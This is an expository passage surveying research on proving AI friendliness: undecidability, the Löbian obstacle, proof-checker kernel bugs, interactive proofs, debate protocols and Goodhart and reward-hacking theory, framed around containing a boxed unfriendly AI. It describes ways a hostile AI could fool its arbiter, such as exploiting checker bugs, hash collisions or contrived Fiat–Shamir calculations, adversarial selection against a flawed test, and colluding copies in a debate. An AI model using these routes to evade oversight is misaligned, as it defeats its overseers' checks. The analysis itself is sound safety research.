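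A crude list can exclude many safe programs. In an experiment on small finite models of programs, Pérez-Acle listed only the models that contained no forbidden action, even in parts that never run. The list included 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. An exact test is possible for models this small, so the list missed the other safe models because it was crude.

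Christiano's arbiter needs only one program on its list, provided that program is friendly and useful. Computability theory does not rule this out. The difficulty is writing the specification, then finding a program and a proof that the program meets it.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI systems from parts with proved properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. It assumes that someone has written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a computer can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to every output. This is feasible for 30 bits, but a 100-character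 input, at 8 bits per character, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

They also describe a much easier method, in which the system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge accepts. The system then satisfies the judge for every input, whatever the network has learned. The network only has to halt, so that there is an output to judge. The proof is simple because nearly all of the difficulty is in writing the judge.

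Putting the network in a loop can break the guarantee. A language model that runs repeatedly as an agent may never stop, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss harm caused by many acceptable outputs together. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a step counter that forces the agent into a final state. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take two weeks on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. They acknowledge that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but does not make it aligned.

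Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs of this kind are no use for containing a superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence to be written in a language that can express any program, and to take the state of the world as its input. But a program may be easy to analyse even if other programs in the same language are not. Christiano's interpreter, for example, can run any program, but it always stops after a fixed number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that formal verification, which engineers have used for tasks such as train scheduling, can cope with problems like epidemics or poverty. This more practical objection is harder to answer, but it is a judgement about existing methods and not a theorem.

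### Undecidable problems and hard problems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that the approach of Melo and colleagues only moves the difficulty. A proof about one finite machine might not apply to the machine a self-modifying AI becomes. A general method for proving safety on all finite machines would conflict with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence of first-order logic is true in every finite structure.

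The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. The complete run of a program that halts fits on a finite grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A logical sentence can require that the first row is the program's starting state, that each row follows from the one before and that the program has halted by the last row. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the program halts. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works in every case. People can still prove particular statements about all finite structures, for example that every finite queue has a last person.

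For a single finite machine, exhaustive search always works in principle, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If P differs from PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, though it would follow if P differs from NP, because PSPACE contains NP.

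He goes further and says that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications can't be checked in sub-exponential time. This doesn't follow, because P could differ from PSPACE even if every PSPACE problem had a quasi-polynomial algorithm. His claim needs a stronger assumption, similar to the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI refuted.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns some safe program into an unsafe one, and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to that property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

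A counterexample shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose the first version of a program always prints 0, and each version replaces itself with one that prints a number 2 higher. Every version behaves differently from the one before, yet it is easy to prove that they all print even numbers. The theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying program, but a designer can choose a program that modifies itself in ways that allow a proof.

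### Preserving friendliness through self-modification

Yudkowsky planned to build a program that would start out friendly and modify itself only if it could prove that the change would keep it friendly. Proof matters because small risks add up. If a program rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, corruption is almost certain. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per rewrite.

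Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found an obstacle to the simplest version of this plan. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system S that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses S.

1. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
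2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict what a more capable agent will do. It knows only that, if the successor takes an action, S proves that the action will achieve the goal.
3. It therefore needs S to prove, for every possible action, the statement "if S proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does".
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove a statement of the form "if S proves φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ.
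5. So S would have to prove that every possible action achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones. No sound system proves this, and the agent can't approve its successor.

Martin Löb proved the theorem in 1955. Let □φ mean "S proves φ", and suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. If S proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ → φ. It would prove □ψ too, because it can verify its own proofs, and would therefore prove φ. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So S proves ψ, and therefore φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

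An agent that reasons in a formal system S can't prove in S that S is sound, so it can't prove that a successor using S is safe to trust, even if the successor is exactly as trustworthy as the agent itself. This differs from the obstacle in Rice's theorem because the agent isn't trying to judge arbitrary programs. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system if it could prove in S that the weaker system was sound, but each generation would then have to use a weaker system than the last. Adding the axiom "S is sound" doesn't help, because the resulting stronger system can't prove its own soundness either.

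Later researchers tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance, a principle called updateless decision theory. If such an agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, and only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it has no reason to modify itself later. It could have included the modified behaviour in its original plan.

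Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself to make new decisions. Another of their results covers agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that the separate choices fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

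### What the impossibility claims assume

Claims that safety proofs are impossible have premises too, and only some of these claims are free of computational assumptions:

| Claim | Unproved mathematical assumption | Other premises |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide the friendliness of every program | None | Programs have unlimited time and memory |
| With a time limit, no checker that is always right is much faster than running the program | None | Programs can run the checker on their own code |
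| No polynomial-time method can always check a fixed finite system | P ≠ PSPACE | The method has to handle the worst specifications |
| No polynomial-time method can verify every AI policy | P ≠ NP | The policies are highly flexible and have to be safe on every input |

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying the safety of a policy (a rule that determines an AI's output for each input) is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if short evidence can always refute a wrong "yes", which in this case is an input on which the AI does harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, but if P equals NP, even they have polynomial-time algorithms. Yao also says that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Showing this would require a concrete assumption about running times, like those that cryptographers use to choose key sizes. A 2026 result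 from the machine-learning conference ICLR, on the limits of filtering an AI's inputs and outputs, also relies on cryptographic assumptions.

Yao's argument also assumes that society will tolerate less and less error as AI becomes more capable, until the acceptable error approaches zero. This is a prediction about people, so it cannot be proved mathematically.

If P equals NP and the algorithms are fast in practice, Christiano's encrypted box would fail, but checking programs would become much easier. People could quickly find a harmful input to a neural network if one existed. Given a specification and a program, they could also find any friendliness proof of reasonable length without needing a superintelligence to write it.

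## Checking a friendliness proof written by an untrusted AI

A boxed AI can submit a proof of friendliness along with its successor program, so that the arbiter only has to check the proof instead of working out for itself why the program is friendly. In 2010 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much this would help if the AI that wrote the proof is hostile.

### The exchange of 2010

Yudkowsky intended his proof techniques for a self-modifying program that trusted people had built and that started out relatively stupid. He thought people would need considerably stronger methods to verify a finished AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence. He also thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and verify an AI it supplied, but be unable to build a friendly AI directly. Another reader agreed, comparing the idea to space suits for horses,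 which nobody ever built because by the time engineers could reach the moon they also had electric rovers.

In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how powerful it is to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language that can express friendliness and in which a stronger mind can find a proof, but they would not need techniques for finding the proof themselves. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem, since even stating friendliness formally is incredibly difficult. But he thought a hostile AI would almost certainly be possible before a friendly one, and added that "we are in trouble" if he and Yudkowsky were both right.

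Christiano also argued that any theory of friendliness would provide such a language for some programs. Another participant used Yudkowsky's own plan as an example. Suppose researchers knew that a program X was friendly and had a list of changes that preserve friendliness. A proof that a new program is friendly could then be the sequence of changes that turns X into that program. The arbiter would check each change against the list, regardless of who chose the sequence.

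One commenter wrote that boxing makes sense only if, among other things, checking a proof of friendliness is easier than producing one. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that this condition is false. When asked why, he said he had tried to write an explanation but gave up because it was getting too long. A third participant imagined a system of equations whose every solution encodes a friendly AI. Finding a solution might be intractable, but anyone could check one by plugging it in. When someone asked whether this was just the P versus NP question, the answer was that even if P differs from NP, people might not learn to certify friendliness before they learn to build it.

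If "proof" means a formal proof of a given specification, checking is easier than finding. A computer can check a proof in roughly the time it takes to read it, while nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. But people would still have to write the specification. The participant with the equations rightly argued that writing them must be easier than writing and solving them, but a builder may not need the equations. It is easy to write a program that halts, although no test can recognize every program that halts. Similarly, trusted programmers might be able to build a friendly AI without having a specification that excludes every unfriendly program a superintelligence could devise. On this reading, "B is false" is a defensible claim about specifications, and Christiano's reply about who finds the proof does not answer it.

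### What a complete proof needs

A complete formal proof of friendliness needs no computational assumption. The arbiter only has to check that each line obeys the rules of the proof system. For example, if line 5 is P and line 9 is "if P then Q", a later line may be Q. If the proof system is sound, no proof of a false statement exists, so a superintelligence can't find one however much computing power it has. Encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because the right key always exists and only the work required to find it stops an attacker.

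The arbiter that checks the proof is a program, so people don't have to read the proof. One reader worried in 2010 that they would have to, which would give the AI a chance to manipulate them. The operators need a sound proof system, a correct checker and a specification that means what they think it means. The arbiter also has to compare the proved statement with their specification symbol by symbol. Otherwise, an AI that is allowed to introduce its own definitions could redefine "friendly" and prove something trivial.

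Mathematicians and engineers check formal proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean. Most of a proof assistant's code helps users find proofs, and this code can be unreliable. In a well-designed assistant, only a small part called the kernel can mark a statement as proved, and it checks every inference. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the simplest assistants, has about 400 lines of code. An untrusted AI can use any method to find a proof, because the operators have to trust only the kernel and the computer that runs it.

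### Bugs in proof checkers

Kernels have had bugs that let users prove false statements. In 2015 the computer scientists Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described one in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle. It allowed two definitions to refer to each other in a circle:

- The type T contains the value "true" and the value of c.
- The statement c says that T has more than one element.

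The type T is defined to contain "true" and the value of c, and c is defined to be true exactly when T has more than one element. If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T contains both "true" and "false", so c is true. Isabelle accepted these definitions, and a contradiction followed. Its developers later added a check for such circular definitions.

In another case, the bug was in a fast evaluator that Coq's kernel relies on. The evaluator confused different values of a type if the type had more than about 255 basic forms, and Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot used this to prove a contradiction. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq.

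A single contradiction can be used to prove anything. Suppose the kernel accepts both P and "not P". From P it follows that "P or this program is friendly", and combining this with "not P" proves that the program is friendly. An AI that found one bug that let through a contradiction could therefore obtain a certificate for any program. Ordinary users seldom run into such bugs because they have no reason to define a type with hundreds of basic forms or one that refers to itself in a circle. A hostile author would look for these cases, so a good record with human users is weak evidence that a checker would resist an AI.

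Few other premises in this subject are as easy to improve as the correctness of the checker. The operators could require several independently written checkers to agree. Christiano's scheme erases the AI before the check, so they could even write a new checker after the erasure and run it on the same encrypted output. They could also prove the checker itself correct. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof of soundness that covers the program down to its machine code. The proof has to assume a set theory stronger than the logic that Candle checks, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also underlies the Löbian obstacle. That would leave doubt about a few axioms and the hardware, which people can study for decades before any AI exists to attack them.

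### Interactive proofs

A complete proof may be very long. A checker that handles a million lines per second needs about 12 days to check a trillion lines. In Christiano's box, the arbiter works on encrypted data, which is slower. If it ran 1,000 times slower, the same check would take about 32 years.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the mid-1980s, can greatly reduce a verifier's work. The verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions and accepts a tiny probability of being fooled. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, is the standard example.

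Suppose an AI claims that a program does no harm on any input. If a formula describes the harmful inputs, anyone can turn it into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. The polynomial equals 1 on harmful inputs and 0 on the others, so its sum over all inputs is the number of harmful inputs, which the AI claims is 0.

Let the input be two bits, x and y, and let the program do harm only when x is 1 and y is 0. The polynomial is p(x, y) = x(1 − y), and its sum over all four inputs is 1. Arithmetic in this example is modulo 101. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0.

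1. The verifier asks for p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 1 − 2x instead, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. The prover's polynomial gives −19 there, which is 82 modulo 101, while the true value is 10. The prover now has to defend the false claim that p(10, 0) + p(10, 1) is 82.
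3. The verifier asks for p(10, y) as a polynomial in y. The true answer is 10 − 10y. The prover sends 82 − 82y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 82.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives −328, or 76 modulo 101. The verifier calculates p(10, 5) without the prover's help, gets −40, or 61, and rejects the claim.

The lie would have passed step 2 if the random number had been 34, because x and 1 − 2x are equal there. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers. If the polynomial has n variables, each of degree at most d, and the random numbers are drawn from a field F, a false claim therefore passes with probability at most nd/|F|, which is 2/101 in the example. In *ZK Proofs*, Katz proves the bound by induction on the number of variables, and *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) states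 it for any cheating prover.

With 100 variables of degree 3 and a field of size 2¹²⁸, the error is at most 300/2¹²⁸, which is less than one in 10³⁶. This bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because its proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. The verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict, since a prover who knew that 34 was coming could prepare for it. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, checked the proof of the bound by machine in Isabelle/HOL. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on their work to verify part of the analysis of a more elaborate protocol.

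In 1992, Adi Shamir used sumcheck to prove that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE in this way. That includes the exhaustive check of a finite machine. But the theorem does not limit the honest prover's work. Adding up 2¹⁰⁰ values one by one would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second about 40,000 years, so even a superintelligence would need a shortcut. The GKR protocol, by Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, is more practical. If the prover can perform a calculation and the calculation has few layers, the protocol lets the verifier check the result with much less work than repeating the calculation.

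### Short arguments

Interactive proofs do little to shorten a trillion-line formal proof. The verifier has to read its input, and reading a formal proof takes almost as long as checking it. Complexity theorists have evidence that no method can shrink every long proof to a short exchange and be sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

Cryptographers get around this by weakening the guarantee. In an argument, as opposed to a proof, convincing evidence for a false statement may exist, but finding it must take an impractical amount of computation. In rough outline, the prover in Joe Kilian's 1992 construction rewrites the long proof so that any mistake affects a large part of the text. It then uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the text and sends the verifier only that. The verifier asks to see a few random places in the text, and the prover shows that they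 match the fingerprint.

The prover could cheat if it knew two texts with the same fingerprint, because it could decide which one to show after hearing the question. Such pairs must exist, since there are more long texts than short fingerprints, so the argument is sound only if the prover can't find one. An AI that found one could get a certificate for an unfriendly program, and the box would then release it. The operators would therefore need another hardness assumption to check the proof, which they wouldn't need with a complete proof. This assumption is probably safer than the one behind FHE, because designers can make hash functions as messy as secret-key ciphers. But the AI can attack it directly, and goes free if it succeeds.

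### A proof that did not carry over

Kilian's method also requires the verifier to question the prover, which is impossible in Christiano's scheme because the operators erase the AI before the arbiter examines its output. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir method of 1986, in which the prover generates the verifier's questions by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages. The prover can then write down the whole exchange in advance.

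Cryptographers had proved this method sound for many protocols in the random oracle model, which idealizes the hash function as a completely random function. A real hash function is a short, fixed program that everyone can read. Researchers already knew of protocols that were sound in the model and unsound with every real hash function, but people had designed those protocols to fail.

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed that the same thing happens to a standard argument based on the GKR protocol, of a type used in practice. Whichever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can construct a calculation and a convincing proof of a false statement about its result. The attacker can even take any calculation and any desired output, and write an equivalent version of the calculation for which the verifier accepts that output, true or not.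 Any guarantee would therefore have to depend on how the calculation is written, not only on what it computes.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the affected situations still "highly contrived", but agreed that the result makes general security proofs for the method impossible. The protocol is ordinary, but the calculation is contrived. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that chooses its own calculations, but not for the operators of a boxed AI, because the AI writes both the successor program and the proof about it, and can make either as contrived as it likes.

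Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the well-known systems Spartan and Aurora. The paper's remedy is to make the first question depend on the generated statement instead of the program that generates it. The system is then provably as sound as the underlying one for ordinary statements. This removes the additional weakness, but it doesn't prove that the underlying system is sound with a real hash function.

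The operators could avoid the Fiat–Shamir method by keeping the AI running inside the box and supplying fresh random questions after each message. This would require more encrypted computation but would not involve a proof about an idealized hash function.

### Debates between AIs

All these methods require a specification that a computer can evaluate. If only people can tell whether an action is good, sumcheck no longer works, because the verifier has to evaluate the specification with numbers like 10 in place of bits, and a person can't judge such an input. Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns answers to questions. Shamir's theorem about PSPACE is false for some oracles.

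In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second AI. Suppose the first AI, A, claims that a calculation of a trillion steps, some of them human judgements, ends in "yes". A describes the state of the calculation halfway through, the second AI, B, says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After 40 rounds a single step remains, which the human judge checks. If the claim is false, at least one half always contains a mistake, so an honest B that can do the calculation will win.

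Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this can work when the honest debater has limited computing power and the dishonest one has no limit. The honest debater needs little more work than the calculation itself, and the number of questions to the judge does not grow with the length of the calculation. In one version, A writes out every step and B points to a mistake. None of this requires a computational assumption, but the theorems have several other premises:

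- A person could in principle check the whole argument, written out in a feasible number of steps.
- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- The judgements are correct.
- One of the debaters follows the honest strategy.

Another of their theorems allows for judges who give different answers on different occasions. It assumes that small changes in the probabilities of these answers have a limited effect on the result, with the limit set by a constant K. If K is 5, changing the probability of each answer by up to 1 percentage point changes the probability of the final verdict by at most 5 points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the calculation. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even if K is 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked a slightly different version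 of this theorem in Lean. They leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, or if no person could follow the argument even in principle.

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, but a debate that skips steps is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose A claims that the product of two secret 300-digit primes is prime. A divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. B can quickly show that the number isn't prime with a standard test, but the test doesn't find the factors. B therefore can't say which range contains one, and A wins the debate with a false claim.

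*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which B does not have to find the mistake. A, called Alice, divides her claim into parts, and B, called Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, she gains even less.

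The first half of the main theorem guarantees an honest Alice at least a certain reward on most questions, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for a fairly small number ρ. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, with ρ equal to 4. A mathematical proof of 1,000 steps is not stable, because one wrong step can ruin it, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could submit Lean proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest.

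The other half of the theorem concerns a dishonest Alice and does not require stability. For every Alice there is a Bob, not much more complex than she is, who keeps her average reward close to what the accuracy of her answers deserves. The bound on his extra complexity includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts in each round. For ten parts this factor is about a billion, so q has to be small. Nobody could carry out the procedure that constructs Bob, because it needs the true answers at every stage. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him.

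The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium and the other conditions hold, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen error level. This might be enough for a training signal, which can tolerate occasional mistakes, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a successor program, where one mistake may be too many. The theorem's history also illustrates the value of machine-checked proofs. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and repaired the error, and they are now among the paper's authors.

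Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. This is a serious problem for containment, because two copies of an unfriendly AI might both care more about getting an unfriendly successor released than about winning the debate.

Their protocols use a single prover and need the calculation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. A cheating prover then has to falsify many judgements, and the verifier can catch it by spot checks. If more than 1 percent of the judgements are false, for example, the chance that 500 random checks miss all the false ones is less than 1 percent. Some of these protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while faster ones need computational assumptions. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 theorem that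 no such method can work for every calculation, because the verifier has to check every judgement if the result depends on each one.

A single judgement may well decide whether a program counts as friendly. If people judge a million possible actions of a program and one of them would be a catastrophe, the program is unfriendly, and a prover could hide this by falsifying just one judgement. Spot checks would then be useful only if someone found a way to define friendliness so that it never depends on a single judgement.

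## What happens when an AI is selected for passing the test

A sound checker can still approve an unsafe program if the specification is wrong. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one participant warned that a friendliness test must have no false positives (unsafe programs that pass), because a transhuman mind would be looking for pathologically bad cases.

Suppose a test wrongly passes one unsafe program in a million, and someone submits unsafe programs at random. After n attempts, the probability that at least one has passed is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This is about 0.1 percent after a thousand attempts, 63 percent after a million and 99.995 percent after ten million. A searcher who can find any flaw that exists will succeed on the first attempt.

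Only an error rate of zero makes a difference to such a searcher. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes. If one in a million of them is an unsafe program, and the test wrongly passes one in a million of those, about 2⁷⁹⁶⁰ unsafe programs pass.

In an interactive proof, the verifier's random questions keep the chance of error tiny whichever claim the AI chooses. A flawed friendliness test has the same flaw every time, so an AI that knows the test can try it on candidate programs and submit one that passes. Keeping the test secret would force the AI to guess, but the AI then couldn't prove that its program meets the specification.

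### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider a regulator who cares about a goal G but can only observe a metric M, and who accepts whatever scores at least some threshold on M. They distinguish four ways in which the relationship between M and G can break down:

- Regressional: M equals G plus random noise, so a high score is partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
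- Extremal: M tracks G in familiar conditions but not in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the connection, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, knows what the regulator will select for and exploits it.

The regressional effect is the mildest, because a regulator who knows how noisy the metric is can discount a high score accordingly. The causal effect would require the AI to interfere with the arbiter. Christiano's scheme makes this hard by erasing the AI before the arbiter runs, although the AI's output could still exploit a bug in the arbiter.

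The adversarial effect is the main danger for a boxed AI, and it can work through the others. For example, a hostile AI has a reason to produce an extremal effect on purpose. People write a specification with certain kinds of program in mind, and the AI can look outside that range for a program that meets the specification but isn't friendly.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X. The agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X, so the agent selects options that serve its goal and also have a large error. Across all options, the agent's metric may have no correlation with its goal. But the regulator's selection favours large values of X, which makes the correlation positive among the options it selects, so the regulator ends up selecting for what the agent wants.

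Most experiments on over-optimization have not involved an AI capable of deliberately manipulating its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how optimizing against an imperfect learned score affects true quality, but the models it used were too weak for such manipulation. According to the paper, its formulas may break down for models that are capable of it.

### When nobody can game a proxy

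Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when someone can optimize a proxy with no risk of making the true goal worse. They study an agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, a reward function assigns points to actions in states, and a policy's value J is its expected total of points. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

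J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the pair formed by the owner's values and the robot's reward is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen can create ties, but the robot never earns more for work that is worth less to the owner.

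This changes if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose it cleans only the attic, and does so 60 percent of the time, earning 0.6 points on average. If instead it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, it earns only 0.5 points on average, although it cleans an average of 1.5 rooms instead of 0.6.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the example. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning a set in which any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another available policy. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result, because both sets contain open sets.

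The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Within an open set, these frequencies can change in any direction that the environment permits. Under each reward function, the value rises fastest in one direction. If this direction differs between two reward functions, some change raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), a change of (1, −2) raises the first value by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

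Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which fails if the action frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. The finite case is arguably the relevant one for Christiano's arbiter, because an output of fixed length can describe only finitely many programs. But the proof starts from the true reward function and adjusts it until two policies tie, so it doesn't help people who can't write that function down.

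The definition is also stricter than an arbiter needs. It counts a test as hackable if the test rejects an excellent program and passes a merely good one, though that mistake does little harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes counting a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimized for the proxy and does worse on the true reward than some baseline policy, which for a box would naturally be to release nothing.

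*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from rewards to predictions. A friendliness proof needs a model of the world to predict the consequences of a program's actions. If the model is imperfect, it may rank one policy above another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward for finite sets of policies do not guarantee an unexploitable model. A harmful program could therefore pass even if the specification describes human values perfectly, because the model contains an error about physics or psychology. However, the paper also derives a limited time horizon within which no large reversal can occur.

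### Rare but large errors

If a test is hackable, a harmful reversal exists, but selection may not find it. Other researchers treat the error as random and ask how stricter selection affects the true goal. The answer depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

Suppose the true values of programs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the test adds an independent error with the same distribution, a program that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, so selecting high scores works fairly well. Now suppose the test has no error except for a bug that adds 100 points to one program in a billion. Only about one program in 10²³ has a true value above 10, so nearly every program that scores above 10 has triggered the bug. Those programs are no better on average than programs chosen at random.

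A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if an error X is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In that case, very strict selection achieves nothing. But if V has no upper limit, and the error is independent and its tail falls off fast enough, the expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

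El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is ρ, selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 percent may do harm. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, safely selecting the best program in a million would require a correlation within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

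The errors may depend on the goal, which can make matters much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but strict selection makes the expected goal fall without limit because extreme errors are most common where the goal is lowest. A hostile AI could create a similar pattern, since it has more reason to disguise a dangerous program than a harmless one.

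Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In the case they call benign, the two follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. Strict selection then still improves the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal disappears among the selected candidates. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. They leave adversaries to future work.

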